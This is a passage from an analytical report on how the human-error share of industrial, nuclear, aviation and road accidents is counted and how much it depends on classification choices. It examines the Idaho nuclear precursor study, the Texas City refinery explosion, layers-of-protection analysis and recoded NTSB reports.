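Suppose the normal probability is 2 in 100,000 and it rises to 10 in 100,000 during the event. If the human-caused failures alone would have raised it to 6 in 100,000, the human contribution is 4/8, or 50 percent.

The analysts report an average of 62 percent, but their table lists 100 percent for 19 of the 23 events and 82, 80, 48 and 10 percent for the others, which averages 92 percent. They do not explain the difference. They probably counted the 11 excluded events as zeros, since that gives 2,120 / 34, or 62 percent. If so, the 62 percent is an average over all the events they could score, including those in which they saw no human cause, while the 92 percent covers only events already chosen for human error.

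Both figures depend on a generous rule for counting failures as human. In what they called a screening analysis, the analysts asked five questions about each failed component, such as whether poor maintenance, a flawed procedure or the staff's technical knowledge had influenced the failure. If any answer was yes, they counted the whole failure as human. The failure of a worn pump would count as entirely human if better maintenance might have prevented it, which helps explain why so many events scored 100 percent.

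The sample favors human causes because the analysts picked well-documented events in which human performance was likely to matter, and they acknowledged that this skewed the results. The 77 percent figure (37 of 48 events) is therefore not an estimate of the human share of events at American plants. Ghosh and Apostolakis, in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2005), also noted that the sample was not very large. The analysts did not divide the errors by reactor-years, so the study cannot show whether people at these plants were becoming more or less reliable.

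The study probably understates operators' errors in emergencies. Precursors rarely go far enough to require the difficult actions that a real accident would, so operators had fewer chances to fail. The study also leaves out what people did right. The operating crew ended the danger in every event, so removing the people from a plant would remove those rescues along with the errors.

Organizations can also create danger without any error in the control room. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe how cooling water at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio leaked through cracks and left boric acid on the steel lid of the reactor vessel. By the time workers discovered the damage in 2002, the acid had eaten away about 70 pounds of steel, and in places only a thin stainless steel lining was left to hold the pressure. The industry knew about this kind of corrosion, and clogged air filters had been a warning sign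 for years. The regulator was preparing to order a shutdown for inspection by the end of 2001, but the company persuaded it to wait until February 2002. The plant's own investigators found that senior managers' bonuses had rewarded production more than safety.

### The 80 percent figure

The U.S. Department of Energy gives a simple breakdown in its handbook. About 80 percent of events are due to human error and 20 percent to equipment. Of the human errors, 70 percent come from organizational weaknesses and 30 percent from the individual worker who touches the equipment. The individual worker therefore accounts for

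0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24

or 24 percent of all events, and organizational weaknesses for 56 percent.

The handbook cites no dataset for these figures. Its note refers to one page in Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) and one in Reason's *Human Error*. Nearby, the handbook reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations attributed three of every four significant events at American plants from 1995 through 1999 to human error, and that another review found human error in 21 of 26 cases of damaged reactor fuel, or 81 percent. It also gives the human share in the Idaho study as 79 percent, although 37 of 48 is 77 percent. These counts make 80 percent a reasonable round number for nuclear events of that period, but none supports the division into 70 and 30.

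That division also requires each event to have one cause. Every event in the Idaho study had several, so the same data can give very different answers. Active errors by operations staff were 41 of the 270 errors, or 15 percent. But 20 events involved some error in operations, which is 54 percent of the 37 events, or 42 percent of the original 48. Reason's figure of 8 percent, from the industry's own root causes, is lower still. The 24 percent falls within this range, but the data give no reason to prefer it to other figures in the range.

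The handbook uses "organizational weaknesses" for almost any latent error, so an engineer's arithmetic mistake would count as organizational even though an individual made it. The Idaho analysts assigned only 11 errors to management and supervision. The handbook's figures therefore show that most errors happen away from the controls, but not that managers committed 70 percent of them.

All the counts behind these figures predate 2001. The Idaho analysts thought that a new federal maintenance rule and industry efforts to correct known problems might already have reduced latent errors, but they had no summary evidence that this had happened.

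### Human reliability analysis

The Idaho analysts counted errors that had already happened. Regulators and plant owners also use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely people are to fail in a possible future accident. They put these estimates into probabilistic risk assessments, which are models that combine possible equipment and human failures to estimate how often a reactor core would be damaged.

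One of the oldest methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in 1983. The analyst breaks a task into steps and looks up a basic error probability for each. Closing a valve in an emergency, for example, might require an operator to notice the alarm, find the right instruction and turn the right switch. If the error probabilities for these steps are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.001, the chance that the operator fails at least one is close to their sum, 0.005.

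Next the analyst adjusts for conditions that increase the probability of error, such as stress, fatigue, a confusing display or too little time. If high stress multiplies each probability by five, the task's failure probability becomes about 0.025, or 1 in 40.

Dependence between errors is the hardest part. If a second crew member checks the work and independently misses 1 error in 100, the chance that both people fail is 0.025 × 0.01, or 1 in 4,000. But checkers are often not independent, like the supervisor who trusted the technician. Swain and Guttmann's method has five levels of dependence, each with a formula that raises the second person's error probability, *N*, given that the first person has already failed:

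| Dependence | Formula | If *N* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

At high dependence, the chance that both people fail is 0.025 × 0.505, or about 1 in 80. That is 50 times the estimate for independent people, and the analyst chose the level of dependence by judgment. Chemical companies make a similar judgment when they decide how much credit to give an operator who must respond to an alarm.

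These estimates matter a great deal to the overall result. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that in some plants' risk assessments, a single human action figured in as much as 40 percent of the estimated frequency of core damage. But the assessments mostly covered what operators do after an accident begins, and most of the errors in the 37 events came earlier. Assessors usually include those earlier errors in equipment failure rates, so they count a diesel generator that a mechanic damaged the same way as one that wore out.

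Folding the errors in keeps the total risk roughly right, but it hides how much of it came from people and can miss dependence between failures. At the South Texas plant, errors in one shared task disabled both diesel generators. A model that treated the generators as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of both failing. The Idaho analysts also found that assessors often discard small errors early because each looks harmless, although several small errors had combined in most of the 37 events. The analysts found no standard probabilities in the traditional sources for failures of command, the most common active errors.

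Researchers have compared such predictions with the behavior of real crews. In the best-known comparison, in the late 2000s, fourteen licensed crews handled emergencies in a control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail. The teams' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and some underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest actions.

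A simulator can be used to check which actions people find hard, but it can hardly be used to check a failure probability such as 1 in 1,000, because a crew would need about a thousand attempts to produce one failure. Even if all fourteen crews succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

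## What does the process-industry record show?

The process industry (refineries, chemical works and fuel depots) has had far more accidents than nuclear plants. Researchers have made many estimates of the share of these accidents caused by human error, but they have calculated hardly any rates because they seldom know how many plant-hours or batches the accident reports cover. The shares also vary more than those in aviation. Brazier (1996), in *Sources of Data For Use in Human Factors Studies*, collected older figures for the chemical and oil industries. These ranged from operator error as the primary cause of 31 percent of accidental chemical releases to human error as the cause of 80 to 90 percent of accidents. He noted that researchers had no accepted scheme for classifying errors, which made their results hard to compare.

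One study in his tables attributed 58 percent of accidents at Japanese refineries to human error. Poor inspection accounted for 19 percent of those accidents, management for 12, design for 12, materials for 10 and repair for 9. Mistakes in running the plant accounted for only 11 percent of them, or about 6 percent of all the accidents, although another 27 percent fell under "other error".

A British study of 921 pipework failures attributed 30.9 percent of them to human error. The figure rose to 41 percent when the researchers added human contributions to other categories, such as a vehicle hitting a pipe or a fitter installing the wrong part. They also sorted the failures by origin into operation (35 percent), design (27 percent) and maintenance (39 percent), all of which involve people.

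### Dangerous occurrences in Britain

British law requires companies to report certain dangerous events, such as a large release of flammable liquid, even if nobody is hurt. In *Learning from Dangerous Occurrences in the Chemical Industries*, Hare, Goff and Holroyd (2015) analyzed 557 such events at chemical sites from 2007 to 2013. They worked for the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. About 30 percent had a human or organizational direct cause, meaning a failure by front-line staff or a "system failure" such as a bad procedure or an incorrect installation.

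The other 70 percent were mostly events like corroded pipes and defective equipment, but people had often contributed to them earlier. The most common underlying causes of the corrosion incidents were failures in planned inspection and maintenance. The Idaho analysts who studied American nuclear plants would have counted many of these incidents as human failures, because they asked whether poor maintenance had influenced each fault.

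Hare and colleagues also analyzed injuries at the same kind of site and found a human or organizational share of 56 percent. An injury, unlike a leak, requires a person near the hazard, often one doing manual work. Only a third of the injury accidents happened during normal operation, and a fifth during maintenance. The 56 percent figure is also less certain, because inspectors had recorded causes for only 347 of more than 2,200 injuries and deaths.

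Even the 30 percent is uncertain. It implies about 167 events, but Hare and colleagues elsewhere count 135 incidents with front-line failures and 189 with system failures. Even if the two groups overlapped completely, the total would be 189, or 34 percent of 557. They do not reconcile the figures. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is a difference in coding, since the laboratory's staff assigned the causes for the first three years of the main study, while the second count relies on HSE inspectors' entries throughout.

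Front-line failures seemed to become less common over the six years, but Hare and colleagues thought under-reporting was as likely an explanation as better work by operators. Over a longer period, the mix of causes shifted toward equipment. Corrosion was a more common direct cause than it had been in incidents from 1991 to 2002, while blockages and overflows were less common, perhaps because procedures and process control had improved. About half of the corrosion incidents since 2010 involved ageing plant, so the share of incidents with human causes need not keep rising as an industry gets older.

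### One European database, several answers

Companies in the European Union must report major chemical accidents, and the European Commission keeps the reports in a database called eMARS. Several groups have used it to study the human causes of accidents.

Tusher, Nazir and colleagues, in *Learning from accidents*, looked for weak non-technical skills among operators, meaning the mental and social skills needed for safe work, such as awareness of the situation, decision-making and communication. Of 103 major accidents from January 2017 to August 2021, 64 had usable reports, and two human factors experts linked 17 of these, or 27 percent, to such weaknesses. Poor decision-making was the most common, found in 10 accidents. Poor communication was found in only two and fatigue in none.

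The 27 percent excludes every operator who lacked technical knowledge or slipped, and every designer and manager. It also depends on what the reports mentioned, and they were not written to record these skills. If a report did not discuss how tired the crew was, the experts could not identify fatigue. Tusher and colleagues acknowledged that some reports were only summaries and that their own reading could be biased.

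In *Contributions and Consequences coming from Human and Organizational Factors to the Accidents*, Yang, Demichela and colleagues instead used the database's own cause codes. They kept the 532 of 1,128 reports that had a human or organizational code. They reported that human error contributed to 40 percent of accidents, but that is 215 of the 532 selected reports. Those 215 reports are 19 percent of all 1,128.

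Yang and colleagues' claim that organizational factors contributed to 93 percent of accidents is based on a percentage of the 1,010 organizational entries. One accident could have several entries, and 71 entries were blank or unknown. If each of those 71 belongs to a separate accident, organizational factors appeared in 461 accidents, which is 87 percent of the selected reports and 41 percent of the full set. The true figures could be higher, because the study put "empty" and "not applicable" in one category, so a box an official left blank was counted the same as a finding of no human cause.

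The next table shows the shares that researchers have drawn from this database. The first row comes from a 1991 study that Brazier summarizes.

| What the researchers counted | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operator error as the primary cause | 97 | 26% |
| Any human error code, among all reports | 1,128 | 19% |
| Any human error code, among reports with a human or organizational code | 532 | 40% |
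| Any human or organizational code, among all reports | 1,128 | 47% |
| Weak non-technical skills | 64 | 27% |

Yang and colleagues treated human error and organizational factors as independent, which they called a simplification. The 1991 study suggests that the two often occur together. Unclear or insufficient procedures contributed to 68 percent of the 19 accidents in which operators had made errors while running the plant, and inadequate design contributed to 79 percent.

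Wood (2018), in *Analysing Accidents and Lessons Learned*, graded the lessons in 108 of these reports, from 2011 to 2017, by how deeply the writers had looked. She works at the Commission's research center, which manages the database. The lowest grade was for reports with no lessons. Next came reports with only technical lessons, such as one about a hole in a tank, and then those that discussed the site's safety management system. Only 18 reports reached the top grade, which was for those that discussed the organization, including its leadership and safety culture. Around two-fifths stopped at technical lessons (42 percent in Wood's text, 39 in her chart).

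She doubted that so many major accidents had purely technical causes. She also noticed that Finland's reports listed the most organizational warning signs, and that at least three of them clearly used a template that included organizational factors. Finnish companies are unlikely to be worse managed than others in Europe. If Finland's investigators found more warning signs because their template covered them, then some of the low human and organizational shares in this database reflect how officials filled out the reports.

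### The aviation scheme applied to refineries

American refinery accidents give almost the opposite picture from American air accidents, even when both are classified the same way. *Human factors analysis and classification system for the oil and gas industry* (Theophilus, Esenowo and colleagues, 2017) used HFACS, the aviation scheme, to classify 11 refinery accidents from 1998 to 2012 that had each killed someone or done extensive damage. The accident reports came from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

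| | Refineries (11 accidents) | Aviation, 2006 FAA study (1,020 accidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational procedures and oversight | 91% | 4.9% |
| Inadequate supervision | 36% | 3.5% |
| Decision errors | 45% | 36.7% |
| Skill-based errors | 9% | 56.5% |

Some of this difference is probably real. Pilots control an aircraft by hand for at least part of each flight, and a momentary slip near the ground can be fatal, while a refinery operator mostly watches instruments and has more time. But the reports also differ. The board investigates a small number of serious accidents and examines management in depth, while most of the FAA study's accidents involved small commuter and charter aircraft, whose crashes get shorter reports.

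Theophilus and colleagues then added categories for the oil industry, such as process safety culture, contractors, poorly managed changes to the plant, and weak regulation. They had found 54 contributing factors in the 11 accidents with the original scheme, and they found 80 in the same accidents with the new one. All 26 extra factors fell into the added categories. Errors and violations by front-line workers stayed at 10, so their share of the factors dropped from 19 to 13 percent.

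### "Out of control"

Chemical plants depend on control systems, the sensors, computers and valves that keep temperatures, pressures and levels within limits. HSE studied 34 incidents in which such systems had failed and assigned each a primary cause, according to the stage of the system's life at which the fault arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the results:

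| Stage at which the fault arose | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

These percentages correspond to 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 incidents. In 15 incidents, the main fault was in the specification of what the system should do, so a system built perfectly to that specification would still have failed. Faults in specification, design and installation make up 65 percent, and all of them arose before the plant's operators had used the system. Operation and maintenance account for 15 percent, which covers mechanics as well as operators.

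HSE chose incidents in which the control system had failed, so an accident in which an operator misused a working system would not have been included. The study therefore does not show how often control systems fail, or that operators are seldom at fault in chemical accidents generally. The sample is also small and old. The 2003 second edition of HSE's *Out of control* repeats the analysis from the 1995 first edition unchanged. HSE maintained that the lessons still applied despite substantial advances in control technology.

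### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. The unit included a distillation tower about 170 feet tall, which separated lighter from heavier hydrocarbons and normally held only a few feet of liquid at the bottom.

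The night crew filled the tower past the range of its level gauge. Crews had often done this in earlier startups, because too little liquid could damage the furnace that heated it. One high-level alarm sounded at about 3 a.m., but a second, which should have sounded soon afterward, failed to sound. The crew then stopped the flow.

The day crew restarted the flow in the morning and, against the written startup procedure, kept the valve that should have let liquid out of the bottom of the tower closed for about three hours. The control room gauge showed a level below ten feet and slowly falling, but the real level was about 158 feet. The gauge worked by buoyancy, and its sensor was completely submerged. As the liquid heated up, it became less dense and pushed up on the sensor less, so the reading fell. Workers could not check the level in the glass tube on the tower because it was too dirty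 to read.

Shortly after 1 p.m., liquid overflowed into the pipe at the top of the tower. Its weight forced open the relief valves, which sent it to a blowdown drum, an old vessel with a chimney open to the air. U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigators calculated that 7,600 gallons of hydrocarbon came out of the chimney in under two minutes. The vapor spread along the ground and caught fire, probably from an idling truck.

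The operators made serious active errors. They overfilled the tower, kept the outlet closed and heated the liquid without checking where it was going. But the gauge showed a safe level. The operator at the control board was handling three process units alone and had worked 12-hour shifts for about a month without a day off. An experienced supervisor had left that morning for a family emergency, and no one with similar knowledge of the unit replaced him.

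Managers had allowed the startup to go ahead with faulty equipment. *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) reported investigators' conclusion that the unit should not have been started with its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve malfunctioning. Managers had also placed work trailers as close as 121 feet to the drum. All of the deaths were in and around the trailers, so the same operator errors might have killed nobody if the trailers had been elsewhere.

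Using the drum instead of a flare was a third management decision. A flare, which burns escaping vapor at a safe height, would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, cost had discouraged refinery officials from installing one.

BP and the board differed mostly in emphasis. BP said in its final report, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), that its staff's failure to follow procedures was a critical factor and had made the consequences much worse. U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". But BP's own list of four critical factors, in Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006), also included the trailers and the design of the blowdown stack. BP held that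 the accident would not have happened if any of the four had been absent.

The organizational findings at Texas City resemble those of other disasters. *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents*, a University of Bristol study, compared investigations of Texas City and eleven other events and found shortfalls in safety leadership before nearly all of them. It did not examine companies that had avoided disaster, so it cannot show how much poor leadership raises the risk.

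### How much credit an operator gets

Human reliability analysis of a whole plant is expensive, so chemical companies often use a simpler method called layers-of-protection analysis. An analyst takes one way an accident could start, estimates how often that happens, and lists the layers that could stop it. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. If the layers are independent, the accident's frequency is

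*F* = *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × ...

where *f* is the frequency of the starting event and each *p* is one layer's probability of failure.

Suppose that a tower's level control fails once in ten years. An alarm should then prompt the operator to stop the flow, which fails 1 time in 10, and a relief valve connected to a flare fails 1 time in 100:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The accident would happen about once in 10,000 years. If the company accepts no more than one in 100,000 years, it needs to reduce the risk another tenfold, for example with an automatic shutoff that fails at most 1 time in 10. In Britain, HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* calls for evidence that companies have assigned safety functions to appropriate layers of protection.

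Analysts usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, as in this example. If they allowed a hundredfold reduction, the company could leave out the automatic shutoff. The limit may seem to underrate operators, who fail much less often than 1 time in 10 in a calm, practiced task.

One reason for the limit is that the layer includes equipment as well as the operator. The sensor must detect the problem, the alarm must sound, the operator must notice it, understand it and act, and the valve must close. If the sensor and alarm fail 5 times in 100, the operator 3 times and the valve 2 times, the layer fails about 10 times in 100, and even a perfect operator would only reduce that to about 7. The alarm also usually comes from the plant's ordinary control system, which the industry's standards credit with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

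Companies commonly give no credit for an operator's response unless there are at least ten minutes between the alarm and the point at which action is too late. A company that wanted to claim that its operators fail only 1 time in 100 would have trouble proving it from drills, which lack the surprise of a real emergency. Some companies allow more credit for a simple, well-rehearsed response with plenty of time and a dedicated alarm.

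The other condition is independence. If a faulty level sensor causes the overfilling, an alarm that uses the same sensor will probably stay silent, so the operator's response gets no credit. A second alarm to the same operator normally doesn't count as a second tenfold reduction either, because someone who misunderstands the first alarm will probably misunderstand the second.

At Texas City, the operators' response to a high liquid level in the tower should not have been counted as a safeguard. Crews had become used to running the tower above its first alarm, the second alarm was broken, and anyone who checked the level saw a falsely reassuring reading from a faulty gauge. The tower had no automatic shutoff with its own sensor, which would not have depended on the crews, the alarms or the gauge.

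In September 2022, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects that accident with Texas City. The Toledo operators had received thousands of alarms in the twelve hours before the accident. An operator cannot treat each of that many alarms as a demand for action, so the tenfold credit for responding to any one of them is no longer justified.

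## How much of the human share depends on how causes are assigned?

People account for 30 or 45 percent of US airline accidents in one agency's files, and for 8, 52 or 92 percent of a single set of causes at nuclear plants, depending on what researchers counted. The pilots and plant workers did not change between counts, so the differences come from how people assigned the causes.

### Where investigators stop

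Aircraft accidents almost always result from a series of events, each with causes of its own, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998). Those causes have earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied control rooms, argued in 1990 that investigators stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach a familiar kind of failure that seems to explain the accident, or when they find something they know how to fix. Human error is familiar, and retraining is nearly always available as a remedy, so investigators often stop at the person nearest the accident.

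Holloway and Johnson's *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents* describes a motorcoach that ran off Interstate 90 at Victor, New York, in 2002. The NTSB found that the driver had fallen asleep because he had deliberately not rested while off duty. It also cited a second driver who saw his fatigue and did nothing, poor oversight by the bus company and its parent company, and the lack of passenger restraints. If the investigators had stopped after the first finding, their account would have been true, but it would have attributed the accident to the driver alone.

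They could also have traced the causes further, to the regulators who oversaw the companies. Johnson and Holloway, in *'Systemic Failures' and 'Human Error' in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, note that one can reasonably hold regulators responsible for every accident in their industry, but that this ignores the laws and politics that limit what regulators can do.

Who employs the investigator also affects which causes get recorded. Brazier found that process companies' accident forms mostly recorded what front-line workers had done. Frequent errors suggest poor working conditions, which could incriminate managers, so he thought most companies would not record such information unless forced to. Only major inquiries were able or willing to name failures of management and culture.

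Even people with the same evidence can stop tracing causes at different points. In September 1991 a Continental Express commuter plane broke up over Eagle Lake, Texas, killing all 14 people aboard. Mechanics had removed screws from the tail the night before, and the next shift had not replaced them. The NTSB majority named the maintenance and inspection staff's failure to follow procedures as the probable cause, and management's failure to ensure compliance as a contributing factor. One member dissented because he wanted the probable cause to include management's failure to establish a culture that enforced the procedures. Anyone who counted only probable causes would have coded the majority's version as human error and the dissenter's as organizational.

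### Hindsight

Once people know how an event ended, the right action looks obvious. People who read about Three Mile Island know that the relief valve was open, but the operators saw an indicator light that suggested it was closed.

Robert Caplan and two colleagues measured this effect in medicine in 1991. They asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which patients were harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The proportion of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

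Accident investigators know the outcome was bad, and they rarely examine the uneventful days on which people did the same things. For example, accident databases don't include a crew that skips a checklist item and lands safely.

A second bias is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions more by their character than by their circumstances. Holloway and Johnson (2006) describe it in *Why System Safety Professionals Should Read Accident Reports* and think it leads engineers to believe that accidents happen only to incompetent people, and therefore not to themselves. Reiman and Rollenhagen argue that both biases also affect safety management, where people may explain an accident in a way that fits the model of safety they already had.

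### One hundred and fourteen accidents, coded twice

Holloway, a NASA engineer, and Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, tested the common claim that investigators blame most accidents on human error. They extracted the causes and contributing factors listed in all 114 full accident reports the NTSB adopted from 1996 through 2004, and sorted them independently.

The two analysts then grouped their categories. "Individuals" covers people such as pilots, drivers and mechanics, "organizations" covers companies and regulators, and "equipment" covers design, manufacturing and breakdowns. When in doubt, they chose human error. Where they differed, the table gives both figures as a range.

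| | Reports | Individuals, share of causes | Organizations, share of causes | Individuals, share of reports | Organizations, share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30 | 42–43% | 44–47% | 70–73% | 63% |
| Rail | 28 | 30–36% | 48–54% | 61–75% | 82–93% |
| Highway | 21 | 31–36% | 42–44% | 76% | 76–81% |
| Marine | 16 | 24–29% | 51–54% | 56–63% | 88–94% |
| Pipeline | 11 | 9–21% | 68–71% | 27–36% | 91% |
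| Hazardous materials | 8 | 14% | 67–71% | 38% | 88–100% |
| All | 114 | 31–32% | 49–50% | 59–67% | 77–83% |

Individuals account for less than a third of the causes but appear in about three-fifths to two-thirds of the reports. People who quote 70 to 80 percent are usually citing the second kind of figure, the share of accidents that involved human error, but many listeners take it as the share that human error caused. By the same method of counting, one could say that organizations cause about 80 percent of accidents.

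Only 15 or 16 of the 114 reports named individuals without naming an organization, and three of those also named equipment. That leaves 12 or 13 reports, about 11 percent, that named individuals but neither an organization nor equipment.

Holloway and Johnson concluded that the criticism of investigators was false, at least for major NTSB investigations. But their figure for aviation, 70 to 73 percent of reports, falls within the conventional range. That figure includes mechanics, whom studies of pilot error leave out. The recoding supports the claim that most air accidents involve an error by someone at the front line, but it undermines blaming the front line for those accidents.

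The results may not apply to ordinary accidents. Holloway and Johnson left out the NTSB's shorter accident briefs, so every accident in their sample had received a full investigation. Wiegmann and Shappell, using the same agency's records for a partly overlapping period, found supervisory or organizational factors in only 16 percent of crew-related accidents, many of them at small carriers. Holloway and Johnson also counted regulators, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 16 and 63 percent. Investigators have more chance to find organizational causes in a longer investigation.

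The human share also depends on how causes are grouped. In *Distribution of Causes in Selected US Aviation Accident Reports* (Holloway and Johnson, 2004), human error was more common than any other single factor. In the highway reports of the later study, the two analysts each found 29 instances of human error, more than they found of company failure (18 and 26) or regulatory failure (18 and 15). Organizational failures outnumber human errors only when company and regulatory failures are added together.

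### Agreement between coders

In 2001 a truck failed to stop at a sign near Mountainburg, Arkansas, and hit a school bus. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's "inability to stop" because of poorly maintained and inadequately inspected brakes. One of the two analysts coded this as human error, poor maintenance and a company failure. The other did not think the board was blaming the driver, and coded it as poor maintenance and a regulatory failure.

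The analysts had more trouble with 27 Canadian aviation reports, because Canada's investigators do not separate probable causes from contributing factors. One analyst found 53 probable causes and 35 contributing factors, and the other found 44 and 71. The first counted 31 human errors among the probable causes and the second counted 33, so human error made up 58 percent of the first analyst's probable causes and 75 percent of the second's. (The paper's text gives 56 percent for the first.) In several 1998 accidents, one analyst recorded flaws in the aircraft's design where the other recorded the management failures behind them.

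The coders in the FAA studies seem to have done better. Wiegmann and Shappell's figure of 0.71 is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of causes on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement is 30 percent, a kappa of 0.71 means the coders agreed on about 80 percent of causes. Raw agreement of 85 percent, roughly what Shappell and colleagues reported, gives a kappa of 0.79 if chance agreement is 30 percent, but 0.70 if it is 50 percent.

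These coders only labeled causes that the NTSB had already separated, and the two analysts of the Canadian reports disagreed most about how to separate causes. Coders might agree more on labels if they had better files. Wiegmann and Shappell noted that coders of military accidents, who often had privileged and much more detailed information, sometimes agreed almost completely.

### Designers' errors and changing habits

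Someone designed every part that breaks, so almost any design flaw can become a human error if the coder asks who was responsible for it. A third of the causes that Reason counted as human were faults of design. Holloway and Johnson put such faults under equipment. Their counts for the 21 highway reports show how much this choice can matter:

| Causes counted as human | Analyst M (85 causes) | Analyst C (95 causes) |
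|---|---|---|
| Errors by drivers and others directly involved | 34% | 31% |
| The above, plus maintenance and design | 51% | 54% |
| The above, plus companies and regulators | 93% | 97% |

All three rows describe the same crashes. How causes are assigned also affects who gets the blame. When international experts revised their account of Chernobyl, they put less weight on the crew's role and more on the reactor's. Amazon has used the phrase "user error" about an outage involving one of its AI tools.

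In 1993, Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who studies industrial safety, collected surveys of incidents from 1960 to 1990. Their estimates of the human contribution ranged from about 20 to about 80 percent, and the later ones were generally higher. He argued that the rise mostly reflected changes in what analysts looked for, since people and their working conditions could hardly have changed that much in thirty years.

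If people made errors as often as before, better equipment could also have raised the human share from 20 to 80 percent by cutting the rate of equipment accidents sixteenfold. A drop that large is conceivable for jet aircraft over those decades, so the rise by itself does not prove Hollnagel's point. The wide differences between estimates for the same industry in the same years are better evidence, because improving equipment cannot explain them.

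Attribution has since moved the other way. AeroSafety World's *The Organizational Accident. Or Not* (2017) describes a shift from blaming pilots to looking for factors "upstream" of them. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, by Johnson and Holloway, gives preliminary results from NTSB reports. The share of causes attributed to operators was smaller in 1996–2004 than in 1976–1984, and the share attributed to organizations was larger. The human share rose again in 2004–2006. Some of the earlier decline may be real, since Baker and colleagues found that pilots improved between the 1980s and 2002. But it is hard to believe that managers became so much worse over the same period, so part of the change probably reflects how causes were assigned.

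David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with technology, draw a stronger conclusion. Dekker argues in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* that human error is a symptom of failure, and that an investigation should start with it and find out why the action made sense to the person at the time. He traces the idea to Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who in 1947 analyzed 460 "pilot error" experiences with aircraft controls. Pilots often operated one control when they meant another, such as the landing gear instead of the flaps, because the controls looked and felt alike. Dekker also objects that people use "human error" to mean a judgment, a cause, a process or an effect, so two people who use the term may not be counting the same thing.

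The symptom view is good advice for an investigator who is about to stop too early. It is hard to test as a theory, because an investigator who is sure that every error has a deeper cause will always find one.

### The 94 percent figure for road crashes

The best-known human share is the claim that drivers cause 94 percent of road crashes. It comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, which summarized the results in 2015. From 2005 through 2007, its researchers investigated 5,470 crashes in which at least one car or light truck had to be towed. They assigned each crash a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. They assigned that reason to drivers in 94 percent of crashes, to vehicles in 2 percent and to the road or weather in 2 percent, and the rest were unknown.

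The critical reason is often the last failure in the causal chain, and the agency warned in the same document against reading it as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. If a driver takes a wet bend too fast, on worn tires, where a warning sign is missing, the critical reason is the driver's speed. The researchers could record the tires and the sign as associated factors, but neither affects the 94 percent. Because each crash gets only one critical reason, that figure depends partly on the rule for where to stop tracing causes.

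In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, called on the Department of Transportation to stop using the figure. She said it was misleading and relieved everyone else, including the department, of responsibility for safety. If people believe that drivers cause nearly all crashes, they have little reason to pay for better roads or demand safer vehicles.

In the highway reports that Holloway and Johnson recoded, by contrast, investigators named organizations about as often as individuals and never cited an individual alone. But the NTSB selects unusual crashes, often ones involving buses or trucks run by companies, while most crashes involve private cars. The 94 percent is still useful if it counts only crashes that would not have happened without the driver's error, whatever else was wrong. It is then a rough upper limit on the share of crashes that perfect driving could prevent,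 although better roads or vehicles could have prevented some of the same crashes.

### What survives recoding

Classifying errors can still be useful. Fitts and Jones got their result by dividing "pilot error" into types, and the most common type they found had a practical remedy. Aircraft designers now give the flap and landing-gear controls different shapes. Wiegmann and Shappell found that accidents involving violations rose from 6 percent of crew-related accidents in 1990 to 46 percent in 1996. A single total for human error would have hidden this rise, although the percentages are unstable because there were about 17 accidents a year. Wiegmann and Shappell also found that training in teamwork and decision-making apparently had little overall effect, and suggested that its designers had relied on single case studies instead of analyzing which errors were common.

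Classification can also link errors to the organizational conditions in which they occurred. *Routes to failure*, a study of 41 accidents to aircraft registered in Taiwan, found statistically significant relationships between organizational inadequacies and errors in operating the aircraft. Some of the association may come from differences between investigations, because thorough investigators are more likely to find both.

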